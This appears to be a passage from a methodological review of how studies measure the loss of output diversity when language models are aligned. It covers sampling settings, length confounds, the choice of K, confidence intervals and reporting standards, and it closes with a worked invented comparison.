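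More prompts help only if they are suitable. Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 prompts themselves and had GPT-4o select another 1,000 from real chat requests. They agreed with 85 of the 100 GPT-4o decisions they checked, so some of the added prompts may have only one sensible answer, which would make any model look repetitive.

### Resampling prompts

A confidence interval should show how much the result might change with a different set of prompts. The usual method is a bootstrap over prompts:

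1. Draw P prompts at random from the original P, with replacement.
2. For each prompt drawn, keep all of its outputs from both models.
3. Compute the average difference between the models.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results.

Treating every output as independent makes the interval much too narrow. In the last row of the table above, the standard error is 0.020, but ignoring the variation between prompts would give 0.003. If several prompts are rewordings of one request, the bootstrap should draw them as a group.

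Resampling individual outputs causes a different problem because it creates duplicates. Ten draws with replacement from ten different outputs contain only 6.5 of them on average, so a set with no repeats would appear to have many.

Wright and colleagues computed their intervals by resampling the 155 topics. *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (2025) reports intervals over five random seeds for its results on NoveltyBench's hand-written prompts. Those intervals measure how much the scores vary between runs, but not how much they would change with new prompts. Neither method corrects bias from a small K.

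### Choosing K from a curve

A pilot run can show how large K needs to be. The experimenter draws perhaps 100 outputs from each model for 50 prompts, uses rarefaction to calculate the score at K = 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and plots one curve per model. If both curves level off, a K just past that point is enough. If the base model's curve is still rising at 100, the score describes only samples of that size, and the study should report the whole curve. If the curves cross, the models' ranking depends on K, so the study can't report a single ranking.

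The slope of a cluster curve is the chance that the next output starts a new cluster. In the ten-output example, that chance is still about 50% for the base model and 20% for the aligned model, so neither curve has leveled off.

In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared models over much larger samples. Their score, "diversity coverage", is the total quality of all distinct answers divided by the highest possible total, so it differs from the coverage that ecologists measure. They report that model rankings were "largely unchanged" as the number of answers grew, but they give no statistic for this.

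Their detailed results include an exception. The table shows how two models scored when asked to list all the answers they could think of.

| Questions | Answers collected | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, fixed lists of answers | 10 | 47.96% | 48.20% |
| | 100 | 92.44% | 92.80% |
| | 1,000 | 96.51% | 94.10% |
| Open-ended | 10 | 3.04% | 3.51% |
| | 100 | 16.17% | 16.47% |
| | 200 | 26.13% | 24.78% |

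GPT-4o scored slightly higher than Llama 8B up to 100 answers, but Llama 8B scored higher at the largest sample size on both kinds of question. On the open-ended questions, the scores were still rising at 200 answers.

These curves may also differ from those for independent samples. When a model lists several answers in one response, the earlier ones are in its context, so it can avoid repeating them. In a separate test with 50 answers per request, a randomly chosen model gave 27.8 distinct answers on average when asked for a list and 13.7 when asked for one answer at a time. The router study also compared only post-trained models. The distributions of base and aligned models can differ more sharply, so their rankings may be more likely to change with K.

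## What published comparisons show once the settings are examined

Nearly all published comparisons find that aligned models give less varied answers than base models. Their conclusions differ on how much variety is lost, which training stage causes the loss and whether it matters. Much of that disagreement arises because the comparisons use different baselines, sampling settings and diversity scores.

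The comparison by Karouzos and colleagues is the most detailed. They scored 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including summaries, math, programming, stories and contested questions. Most tasks had 500 prompts, and each model wrote 16 outputs per prompt at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. They published scores for every model and task, so readers can check most of their conclusions.

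### The choice of baseline

The developers of Olmo 3 released its weights after each stage of post-training, along three routes. Think begins with SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning examples from two other models, followed by DPO and reinforcement learning. Instruct starts from the Think model after SFT and is fine-tuned again on 2.2 million examples from more varied sources, before its own DPO and reinforcement learning. The six RL-Zero models are trained from the base model with reinforcement learning alone.

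The table shows how much of the base model's mean pairwise embedding distance remained after each stage, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Route | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | No SFT | No DPO | 93% |

Think lost 62% of the distance at its first stage and had no net loss after that. Instruct ended at a similar level but lost much of its distance during DPO. Karouzos and colleagues link the difference to the training data, since examples from only two models may teach a narrow range of answers. That is plausible, but no run changed only the number of source models. Instruct's SFT also started from a model that had already narrowed, so its 62% is a partial recovery.

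A study that measures diversity loss from an SFT model instead of the base model can miss most of it. Kirk and colleagues started from SFT and compared it with RLHF and best-of-N sampling, in which a reward model picks the best of several outputs. For Olmo 3, the same starting point would show no loss for Think and a 45% loss for Instruct, even though both final models are far less varied than the base model.

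Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF makes summaries of the same text more alike than SFT does. This finding is still fairly secure because, although their word-level diversity score, EAD, barely corrects for length in sets of 16 short summaries, their embedding-based diversity score also fell sharply.

### Olmo 3's shared sampling settings

Karouzos and colleagues found that the shared settings lowered the base model's mean pairwise distance by 11%, which they consider too little to explain a 62% drop.

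The check lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6, which narrows the distribution, and raised the nucleus threshold from 0.7 to 0.95, which lets in more tokens. Together, these changes raised the distance by 10% on news summaries from CNN/DailyMail but lowered it by 32% on the simple Python problems of MBPP. Because the two changes work in opposite directions, the effect of temperature alone could be considerably larger than 11%.

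The check also tested only the base model. When a user moves from the base model at its recommended settings to Think at the shared settings, the average distance falls from 0.37 to 0.12, or by about 67%. The drop is 63% when both models use the shared settings, so that comparison slightly understates the loss this user would see.

The 62% figure applies only to the settings used, so it doesn't show how much variety the aligned models would regain at a higher temperature. If post-training had only sharpened the distribution, the relative gap would shrink as the shared temperature rose. Running every model at a temperature of 1 with no nucleus cutoff would have tested this. The Qwen3-14B study found a large gap at that temperature, so a gap can appear without a low temperature.

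#### Answers without reasoning

Another setting is whether the Think models reason before they answer. Karouzos and colleagues turned reasoning off by starting each output with an empty reasoning block. They report that diversity did not recover on any task, but their table shows exceptions for summaries.

| Task | Base | Think | Think without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (Reddit posts) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
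| CNN/DailyMail | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| XSum (news) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 |
| GSM8K (math) | 0.172 | 0.051 | 0.052 |
| WritingPrompts (stories) | 0.540 | 0.199 | 0.245 |

On TL;DR, turning reasoning off restored most of the base model's distance but also made the summaries worse. A judging model preferred Think's summaries to the reference summaries 38% of the time with reasoning on and 13% with it off, so some of the recovered distance may come from bad summaries. On most other tasks the distance hardly changed, which supports the broader conclusion that the narrowing is in the trained weights.

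### Length and wording in the Olmo 3 study

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that output length doesn't explain their results. They averaged length and embedding distance over all 13 models for each task, then compared the tasks. Average output length was similar on GSM8K (137 words) and TruthfulQA (142 words), but the average embedding distance was 0.128 on GSM8K and 0.262 on TruthfulQA.

This comparison averages over models, so it can't detect length bias between base and aligned models. If aligned answers were twice as long as base answers on every task, and the extra length alone halved the distance between aligned answers, GSM8K and TruthfulQA could still have similar average lengths and different average distances. A useful check would compare base and aligned models within each task.

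They also treat the summarization tasks as controlled for length because summaries have a natural limit. But outputs averaged 283 words on TL;DR and 158 on XSum, whose reference summaries are single sentences. Some models probably kept writing after finishing the summary.

The choice of embedding model is a better reason to think that length had a limited effect. Karouzos and colleagues used a version of mpnet, and Liu and Shu found that mpnet similarity changed little when they cut the same comments to different lengths. The effect of length on the embeddings alone is therefore unlikely to explain a loss as large as 62%.

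#### Whether wording became more varied

On WritingPrompts, EAD rose while embedding distance fell, so Karouzos and colleagues conclude that diversity of meaning collapsed but diversity of wording didn't. EAD may instead have risen because the base model's stories repeat themselves, which would make the base model's EAD low.

The temperature check suggests this happened. Moving the base model to the shared settings lowered its EAD by 18% on average, but by 34% to 37% on the three tasks with the longest outputs.

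| Task | Base EAD, recommended settings | Base EAD, shared settings | Think EAD, shared settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| WritingPrompts | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| PRISM (contested questions) | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| WildBench (chat requests) | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| GSM8K | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.32 |

Base models tend to fall into loops at low temperatures, and long outputs leave more room for loops. That would explain why the base model's EAD is so low on the first three tasks. On GSM8K, where outputs are short, EAD fell after post-training.

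EAD also corrects poorly for length at this scale. Karouzos and colleagues averaged it over sequences of one to five tokens, used the same vocabulary size for each, and capped the result at 1. A score that compares wording between pairs of outputs would better test whether Think produces similar stories in different words.

### Long answers that combine several short ones

Lake and colleagues argue that aligned models make up for much of their lost variety by giving longer answers. They drew five answers per question from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base and chat models, using 434 questions on controversial topics and 50 open-ended requests. They sampled at a temperature of 0.5 with a limit of 768 tokens and a repetition penalty, which made tokens that had already appeared less likely.

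On the open-ended requests, the share of distinct word stems that two answers had in common rose from 0.11 in the base model to 0.34 in the chat model, while the average answer grew from 149 to 552 words. Length probably accounts for some of this rise in overlap, because two long answers on the same subject have more chances to use the same words. Other factors also affect overlap. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to the controversial questions averaged 98 words, compared with 412 for Llama 2 Chat, yet they overlapped more, at 0.45 compared with 0.36.

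The repetition penalty may also have affected the two models differently. Without it, the base model would probably have repeated itself more at such a low temperature. The result therefore reflects how the penalty changed Llama 2's distribution as well as what the two models learned.

The paper's main argument is that one chat answer, which usually presents both sides of a controversial question, contains most of the useful content of several base answers. The chat model's answers still became more alike. GPT-4 labeled each answer's position as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Chat answers to the same question mostly had the same label, usually "both", while base answers varied more. Position labels depend much less on word counts than overlap does, so they are better evidence of a real loss of variety between answers.

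Lake and colleagues left out coding, rewriting and summarization requests, so their result doesn't show that long answers make up for lost variety on those tasks.

They also tested whether the base model could imitate the chat model. With a summary of the chat answer in the prompt, the base model's answers to the open-ended requests overlapped with the chat answer by 0.33, compared with an average of 0.34 between pairs of chat answers. But the 0.33 is the highest of five overlaps, which raises the score, and drawing more answers would raise it further. The test shows that the base model can write answers like the chat model's, but not that it often does.

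### Diversity among correct answers

Much of a base model's variety may come from mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues therefore computed the embedding distance twice on six tasks with checkable answers, once over all 16 outputs and once over only the correct ones, using only prompts with at least two correct outputs. If the gap between models disappears when only correct outputs are counted, post-training mostly removed varied errors.

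The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model. The last column is the gap among correct outputs divided by the gap among all outputs.

| Task | Base, all | Instruct, all | Base, correct | Instruct, correct | Share of gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.411 | 0.093 | 0.123 | 0.091 | 10% |
| MATH-Geometry | 0.198 | 0.101 | 0.145 | 0.087 | 60% |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.291 | 0.069 | 0.196 | 0.058 | 62% |
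| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.078 | 0.135 | 0.074 | 65% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.146 | 0.057 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 70% |
| IFEval (formatting instructions) | 0.349 | 0.154 | 0.333 | 0.155 | 91% |

Wrong programs account for nearly all of the gap on HumanEval, but more than half of the gap remains on the other tasks. The paper's summary gives different shares for two tasks, 38% for MBPP and 83% for IFEval, possibly because it averages over more models.

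#### Different problems and different numbers of answers

The correct-only scores cover different sets of problems for the two models. The base model's score includes only problems that it solved at least twice, which are probably the easier ones. Correct programs for an easy problem often look alike, so the base model might appear more varied if it could also solve the harder problems. The 10% figure for HumanEval may therefore understate how much post-training reduced the variety of correct solutions.

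The HumanEval figures are also inconsistent. In one table, the base model's accuracy is 18%. In another, it has a 1.6% chance of solving a problem in one attempt and solved 14% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. If only 14% of problems have any correct program, no more than 14% of all programs can be correct, so the two tables can't both describe the same set of graded outputs. If the second table is right, the base model's correct-only score is based on at most 23 of HumanEval's 164 problems.

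Here, as on GSM8K, unequal numbers of correct outputs affect the Vendi score. At 18% accuracy, the base model has about 3 correct programs out of 16, while Instruct after DPO has about 12. The base model's correct programs have a larger mean pairwise distance (0.123 compared with 0.095) but a lower Vendi score (1.5 compared with 1.6). The unequal counts can cause this reversal, since three programs from each model, with every pair at the mean distance, would score about 1.4 for the base model and 1.3 for Instruct.

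Karouzos and colleagues also compared the programs' structure. They parsed each correct program into a tree and calculated how much of the structure two programs did not share.

| Test | Base | Instruct | Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 0.590 | 0.593 | 0.531 |
| MBPP | 0.927 | 0.693 | 0.590 |

One paper compares Think's 0.53 on HumanEval with the base and RL-Zero models' 0.89 on MBPP, which is a different benchmark. When the models are compared on the same benchmark, diversity barely falls on HumanEval but clearly falls on MBPP. Between 15% and 30% of HumanEval's text also overlapped with the SFT and DPO datasets, so some of its problems may have appeared in training, and memorized solutions would look alike.

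IFEval counts an answer as correct if it meets a formatting rule, such as a word limit, so an off-topic answer can pass. The 91% may therefore include some variety that no user would want.

#### A comparison on matched problems

*Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) avoids several of these problems. It compares models trained on varied reasoning examples with models trained on examples similar to one another, using 32 responses to each of 3,822 questions. A question counts only if both models gave at least two correct responses of sufficient length. The score measures how many neighboring word pairs two responses do not share, using only the first 128 or 512 words of each. The paper averages scores within each question first, so a model with more correct responses to a question gets no extra weight.

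The same method would work for comparing base and aligned models. It uses the same questions and the same amount of text for both, and the expected pairwise distance doesn't depend on the number of responses. But it leaves out short answers, differences that appear late in a response, and problems that only one model can solve.

#### More good answers or more varied ones

Two measures of diversity among good outputs can give opposite results. Suppose a base model and an aligned model each produce 16 outputs. Four of the base model's outputs pass a quality check, and all four are different. Fourteen of the aligned model's outputs pass, but they fall into 6 groups of matching answers. The aligned model has more distinct good answers, 6 compared with 4, but the base model scores higher on how often two good outputs differ, because none of its good outputs match.

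Shypula and colleagues measure diversity after accounting for quality. Karouzos and colleagues summarize that study as finding that preference-tuned models retain higher diversity among high-quality outputs. An aligned model can score higher on such a measure despite having a narrower distribution if many more of its outputs pass the quality check. A higher score therefore supports the claim that aligned models can give users more usable variety in a fixed number of attempts, but not the claim that post-training leaves the range of good answers unchanged.

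Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether variety improves majority voting, which keeps the most common answer. On MATH-Algebra, Think without reasoning and one RL-Zero model were each right about 49% of the time. Voting over 16 outputs raised accuracy by 7 percentage points for Think and 15 for RL-Zero, whose correct outputs were about twice as far apart. They attribute the larger gain to this variety. But voting compares only final answers, so different routes to the same answer don't help by themselves. Voting works best when the wrong answers differ from one another, so the larger gain may come more from varied errors than from varied correct outputs.

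### Answers too short for length to matter

Asking for a single number avoids most of the problems with length and embeddings. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked models for a random integer from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers from each. They compared the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base models with four aligned versions of each, trained with different combinations of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.

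The aligned models deviated from a uniform distribution by roughly ten times as much as the base models, or more. The most common answer was 7 for all the aligned models, as it was for the base models. West and Potts report that the problem persisted when they used temperature to account for differences in entropy. The larger models were less uniform than the smaller ones, both before and after alignment.

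When asked for ten numbers in one response, however, some of the 70-billion-parameter aligned models used the numbers more evenly than the base model did, partly because they avoided repeats. Ten random draws from 11 numbers usually contain about three repeats, as the base models' sequences did, but the aligned models most often produced none. An even overall distribution therefore doesn't show that a model's choices are random.

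West and Potts then had the models play 500 ten-round games of rock paper scissors at a temperature of 1, with no nucleus or top-k cutoff. The opponent could see the model's probability for each move and always countered the most likely one. A perfectly random player would break even on average. The table gives wins minus losses per 100 rounds, along with results for a hiding game in which random play would score about 71.

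| Model | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hiding, 8B | Hiding, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| SFT only | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Llama's own aligned version | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The base models did best in every case, although even they were predictable enough to lose at rock paper scissors. The games don't show whether a higher temperature would have helped the aligned models. A flatter distribution over the moves would make any model harder to beat, as long as it kept choosing valid moves.

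#### Exact probabilities

Even 1,500 samples give only an estimate of a model's distribution. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the distribution directly from the models' token probabilities. The prompt asked for a random integer between 1 and $N$, where $N$ ranged from 5 to 100. For each integer $n$, the calculation is

$$P(n) = \sum_{v}\Big[\prod_i P(v_i \mid \text{prompt}, v_{<i})\Big]\,P(\text{stop} \mid \text{prompt}, v).$$

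Here $v$ is a way to write the number in tokens, with or without a space before it. The product is the probability of writing those tokens, and the last factor is the probability of stopping there. Without that factor, the probability of answering 1 would include cases where the model goes on to write 17. Ansari then divided each $P(n)$ by the total for all valid integers.

Ansari compared 15 base models with their instruction-tuned versions at temperature 1 with no cutoff. For $N=30$, the tuned version had lower entropy in every pair. The table shows some of the results as effective numbers, where a uniform choice would give 30.

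| Model | Base | Tuned | Most likely integer, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 28.3 | 24.4 | 17 → 17 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 29.1 | 13.4 | 19 → 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.8 | 6.5 | 25 → 14 |
| Qwen3 4B | 26.2 | 1.1 | 15 → 17 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 28.5 | 1.0 | 5 → 17 |

Length, a small K and the nucleus cutoff can't explain these differences. Adding a top-p of 0.95 usually moved the distribution only slightly further from uniform. The median increase was 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 0.967 when $N=30$, while instruction tuning added 0.115 to 0.831.

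Tuning also changed which numbers were most likely. The probability of 17 rose in ten pairs and fell in five. The base version of Qwen3 1.7B gave 17 a probability of 18%, the highest of any number, but the tuned version gave it only 0.04% and made 15 the most likely. Changing the temperature can't undo such a change in ranking. For Gemma 3 4B, raising the temperature wouldn't restore much variety either. The tuned version gave 17 a probability of 99.96%, which would still be at least 90% at a temperature of 2 if the model sampled each number in a single step.

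The main remaining confound is the prompt. The base models were given two worked examples, with 4 and 9 as the answers, while the tuned models were given a chat request and the opening text "Answer: ". The examples may have made the base models' answers more varied. Ansari also used one main English wording, tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters, and turned off Qwen3's reasoning.

Normalizing over valid integers can also hide a model's failure to answer. The Mistral 7B base model looked more uniform than any model in the final analysis, but it gave a bare integer only 2.7% of the time. Ansari excluded every model that did so less than 10% of the time.

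#### Entropy from the top five tokens

Entropy calculated from only the most likely tokens can be misleading. *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (Mohammadi, 2024) compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version at a temperature of 1. One test drew 200 continuations of "Grace Hopper was", each up to 128 tokens long. Another measured token entropy in 100 short stories about a startup's chief executive, calculated from only the five most likely tokens at each step.

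The chat model had lower entropy, and its texts about Hopper formed tight clusters. But summing over only five tokens can make a flat distribution look narrow. If 100 tokens are equally likely, the sum over five of them is only 0.33 bits, compared with 2.32 bits if only five tokens are possible and all are equally likely. This error usually understates the entropy of the flatter distribution, so the measured gap is probably too small. A larger weakness is that each test used only one prompt, so the gap may be a different size for other requests.

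### The studies and their controls

The table includes two comparisons from earlier sections.

| Study | Main controls | Main gaps | What stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Same K; separate per-prompt and across-prompt scores | Starts from an SFT model; EAD corrects length poorly in small sets | RLHF reduces per-prompt variety further than SFT alone |
| Lake and colleagues | Position labels and helpfulness ratings | Low temperature, repetition penalty and unequal lengths | Answers agree more, but each can cover several views |
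| Mohammadi | Temperature of 1; fixed length limits | One prompt per test; top five tokens only | A narrower distribution on the prompts tested |
| Shypula and colleagues | Output quality | More good outputs can raise the score without a wider distribution | Aligned models can offer more usable variety |
| West and Potts | Short answers; many samples; entropy checked in the number task | Games at one temperature only | Aligned models are more predictable in these tasks |
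| Karouzos and colleagues | Same K and settings; separate scores for correct answers | Aligned models at one temperature; no length check within tasks; unmatched correct answers | A large loss of variety in meaning, but its exact size and the rise in varied wording are uncertain |
| Ansari | Exact probabilities; no effect of K; no cutoff | Different prompt formats; number choices only | Lower entropy after tuning in all 15 pairs |
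| Cheng and colleagues | Length in the regression; 100 outputs per prompt | Total entropy depends on cutoffs and on where outputs end | Lower entropy per token after tuning |
| Liu's study of Qwen3-14B | Same K; temperature of 1 | Counts near the maximum; clusters based on spelling | A large loss, but of uncertain size |

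## What to report, with one comparison worked from start to finish

Several published diversity gaps are hard to interpret because the papers leave out details, such as how long each model's answers were. The table lists what a diversity comparison should report.

| Item | What to state | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Exact version of each model, the serving software or provider, and the access date for online models | The weights behind a product name can change |
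| Prompts | The full template for each model, including any worked examples or opening text for the base model, and whether reasoning was on | These affect how often a base model stays on task, how long it writes and how varied it is |
| Decoding | Temperature, top-p, top-k, min-p, repetition penalty and token limit | The same settings can affect the two models differently |
| Sample | K, the number of prompts, and how many prompts are rewordings of one another | Many scores change with K, and reworded prompts add little independent evidence |
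| Length | Mean, median and spread for each model, and the share of outputs cut off at the limit | Most scores change with length, and a few very long outputs can distort the mean |
| Tokenizer | Which tokenizer set the token counts and the vocabulary size in EAD | A token can represent more text in one model than in another |
| Cleaning and filtering | The exact rules, and how many outputs per prompt each model has left | Filtering can leave unequal K |
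| Score | The formula, its parameters, the code version, and any embedding model or clustering rule | Scores with the same name can differ |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval over prompts, and the method behind it | The gap might not hold for other prompts |
| Outputs | All raw text from before cleaning | Readers can recompute the score or try another one |

### What existing guidance asks for

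General guidance on evaluating language models covers roughly half of this list. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) recommends reporting the exact model version, prompt, sampling settings, software and access date. It counts a replication as successful if the new results fall within margins set in advance, such as two standard deviations from the original mean. This criterion suits diversity research, where repeated runs aren't expected to produce the same texts.

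The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together AI evaluation bodies from nine countries and the European Union, gives similar advice for capability tests. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) asks evaluators to document temperature, top-p, top-k, the number of trials per item and the provider, and to keep full logs. It warns that the same model can have materially different capabilities depending on the provider. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) goes further and asks researchers to publish their exact prompts and the models' outputs.

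*SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a reporting standard for software engineering research, requires a confidence interval for every main result. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) asks for the number of questions and, where questions are related, the number of groups they form. On two popular tests, standard errors that accounted for such groups could be three or more times as large as those that ignored them. The checklist in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) asks researchers to state which source of variation their error bars describe. In a diversity study, this tells readers whether an interval covers new prompts or only new samples for the same prompts.

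These guides mostly concern accuracy. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* says most clearly that output lengths should be reported with every diversity score. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) does this well, listing average length next to its repetition scores for OLMo 7B at each temperature and top-p. Outside diversity research, *Broken on Arrival* (2026), a study of faulty model files, recorded whether each output reached the token limit.

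*We Need to Measure Data Diversity in NLP* (2025) also asks researchers to define what they mean by diversity and to choose how they measure it deliberately and transparently. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and Melnik, 2025) reviewed over 300 papers and found many measures and many inconsistencies between papers.

Describing a diversity score in words isn't enough, because the description may not match the formula. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* describes its compression ratio as compressed size divided by original size, but its formula divides the original size by the compressed size. The published values are above 2, so they must come from the formula. Anyone who computed the score from the description would get the inverse, and higher values would mean more diversity instead of less.

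Filtering rules need to be reported just as precisely. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) recommends publishing the exact rule that turns text into a score, and reporting the share of usable answers for each condition instead of one figure per model. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) audited its own ranking of eight model variants and found four further results that depended on undocumented choices. One of those choices was the time limit after which a slow model counted as unavailable.

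### What papers leave out

Even basic settings are often missing from public records. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined 50,461 benchmark results from leaderboards and other public sources. The token limit was missing for 95.6% of them and the temperature for 93.9%. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported results for the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of them on average. Some of the missing settings may appear in papers that the study's database doesn't draw on, and few of the results concern diversity, so diversity papers could report these settings more often.

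Karouzos and colleagues report more than most researchers do. They give K, temperature, top-p, the token limit, the number of prompts for each task and a formula for every score, and they release their code. But the paper gives output length only as an average over all 13 models, and it omits confidence intervals, the base model's prompt format and the share of outputs that reached the token limit. Each model's output length and cutoff rate would help show whether the base model's low EAD on stories came from endless repetition.

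An unclear setting can be as unhelpful as a missing one. In their benchmark of linguistic diversity, Guo and colleagues describe their decoding as "nucleus sampling (t=0.6) and top-k sampling (k=0.9)". Top-k is a number of tokens, so it can't be 0.9. They probably used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9, but the 0.6 could be the nucleus threshold. They describe their length control more clearly, saying that they compute each ratio on a random sample of 40,000 word sequences.

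### An invented comparison

All the numbers in this example are invented, so the size of the gaps isn't evidence about real models. An experimenter asks a base model and its aligned version for short-story plots, using 300 prompts and 16 outputs per prompt. Both models run at a temperature of 1 with no cutoff.

The experimenter measures diversity of wording with the type-token ratio of each prompt's pooled outputs, and diversity of ideas with a count of clusters. A judge rates each output's writing from 1 to 10. A separate filter removes outputs that aren't plots, because a base model may write a fluent book review instead.

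The experimenter then tries other temperatures on a separate set of prompts, to avoid choosing the settings based on the final prompts. Both models reach a rating of 6.0, the base model at a temperature of 0.7 and the aligned model at 1.3.

| | Base, 1.0 | Aligned, 1.0 | Base, 0.7 | Aligned, 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean writing rating | 4.0 | 7.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Mean length in words | 100 | 250 | 110 | 280 |
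| Plots among 16 outputs | 8 | 16 | 10 | 15 |
| Equally likely plots the model chooses from | 20 | 8 | 14 | 10 |
| Vocabulary constant $k$, all outputs | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Vocabulary constant $k$, plots only | – | – | 3.4 | 3.25 |

The scores are calculated from the last three rows. By Heaps' law with an exponent of 0.7, a pool of $N$ words has a type-token ratio of $kN^{-0.3}$. With $S$ equally likely plots, $K$ attempts produce an expected $S[1-(1-1/S)^K]$ different plots. Each output that isn't a plot forms its own cluster. For simplicity, the figures are the same for every prompt.

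| Comparison | Ratio, base | Ratio, aligned | Gap | Clusters, base | Clusters, aligned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive: temperature of 1, all text | 0.437 | 0.249 | −43% | 14.7 | 7.1 | −52% |
| Ratio on 1,000 words per model | 0.504 | 0.378 | −25% | 14.7 | 7.1 | −52% |
| Equal writing quality | 0.453 | 0.415 | −8% | 13.3 | 8.9 | −33% |
| Plots only, unequal K | 0.428 | 0.409 | −4% | 7.3 | 7.9 | +8% |
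| Plots only, K = 10 for both | 0.428 | 0.409 | −4% | 7.3 | 6.5 | −11% |

The naive comparison computes the ratio from 1,600 words of base model output and 4,000 words of aligned model output. Using 1,000 words from each shrinks the gap in wording from 43% to 25%. This limit applies only to the ratio, because clustering under the same limit would compare ten base outputs with only four aligned ones.

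Matching the writing quality narrows the base model's choices and widens the aligned model's. The gap in wording falls to 8% and the gap in ideas to 33%, but 6 of the base model's 13.3 clusters still aren't plots.

Once the filter removes those outputs, the aligned model has 15 left and the base model has 10, so the aligned model appears to produce 8% more distinct plots. With ten outputs from each model, it produces 11% fewer. The full difference is larger, because the aligned model draws from a pool of 29% fewer distinct plots and ten outputs are too few to include them all.

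The last row doesn't answer every question. At the original temperature of 1, someone who asks each model 16 times gets, on average, 6.7 different plots from the base model and 7.1 from the aligned one. The aligned model is therefore slightly more useful to that person, although its range of plots is much narrower.

The final gap of 0.8 plots also needs a confidence interval, because in a real study the gap would vary between prompts. If its standard deviation were 1.6 plots, the 95% interval over 300 independent prompts would run from 0.6 to 1.0. If the 300 prompts were instead five rewordings each of 60 requests, and every rewording of a request gave the same gap, the interval would run from 0.4 to 1.2.

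### The order of the adjustments

The example introduces the word budget early to show its effect, then redraws the words after every later change. In practice, the experimenter should remove any reasoning text, set the temperatures, filter the outputs, equalize K and control length, in that order, because each choice affects the ones that follow.

Temperature comes early because it changes both the length of the outputs and how many are usable. In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025), mean length fell from 422 tokens at a temperature of 0.5 to 376 at 1.0. Length can also rise with temperature. When *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) asked models for numerical ratings, one model wrote more and more text at high temperatures and stopped giving ratings, so the researchers dropped the rows where they were missing. Because temperature can change length, *How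 Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?* (2026) reports mean length at each temperature.

In the invented comparison, filtering at the original temperature of 1 leaves eight base outputs. With eight plots from each model, the counts are 6.73 and 5.25, a gap of 22%. After changing the temperatures, the experimenter would have to filter new outputs and choose K again.

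Equalizing K before filtering fails too. If the experimenter takes ten outputs from each model at equal quality and then removes those that aren't plots, about six base outputs and nine aligned ones remain. The expected counts are about 5.2 and 6.3, so the aligned model appears to have 21% more ideas even though its range is narrower.

Length control comes last because cutting text can remove the part that would make an output fail the filter. A base model's output might begin with a plot and drift into an advertisement after 80 words. If the experimenter first cuts every output to 50 words, the filter will keep this one.

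### A test for readers

If a paper leaves out an item, and some plausible value of that item could erase or reverse the reported gap, readers can't judge the paper's conclusion. Otherwise, the omission only makes the size of the gap less certain.

Suppose a paper reports a lower type-token ratio for the aligned model but no output lengths. With a vocabulary growth exponent of 0.7, a ratio 20% lower would be fully explained if the aligned outputs were 2.1 times as long. For a ratio 70% lower, they would have to be about 55 times as long, which is implausible for most tasks. Without the lengths, readers can't judge the smaller gap, but the larger one probably reflects something besides length.

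| Missing item | Conclusion impossible to judge | Conclusion only less precise |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature and cutoffs | In most cases, because they can change the ranking | The paper shows a similar gap over a wide range of settings |
| Length for each model | A ratio score with a modest gap | A cluster count, or answers of fixed length |
| K | A score that changes with K, if K may differ between the models | Mean pairwise distance |
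| Base model's prompt, filtering rules and outputs left | An open-ended task on which the base model often drifts | Nearly all outputs from both models are valid |
| Exact formula | Versions of the score can rank the models differently | All common versions agree on the ranking |
| Confidence interval | Few prompts or a small gap | Hundreds of unrelated prompts and a large gap |
| Tokenizer | Models from different families, with a small gap in a token-based score | Both models use the same tokenizer |
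| Exact model version | An online model that has changed since the study | Open weights that the paper identifies by name and training stage |

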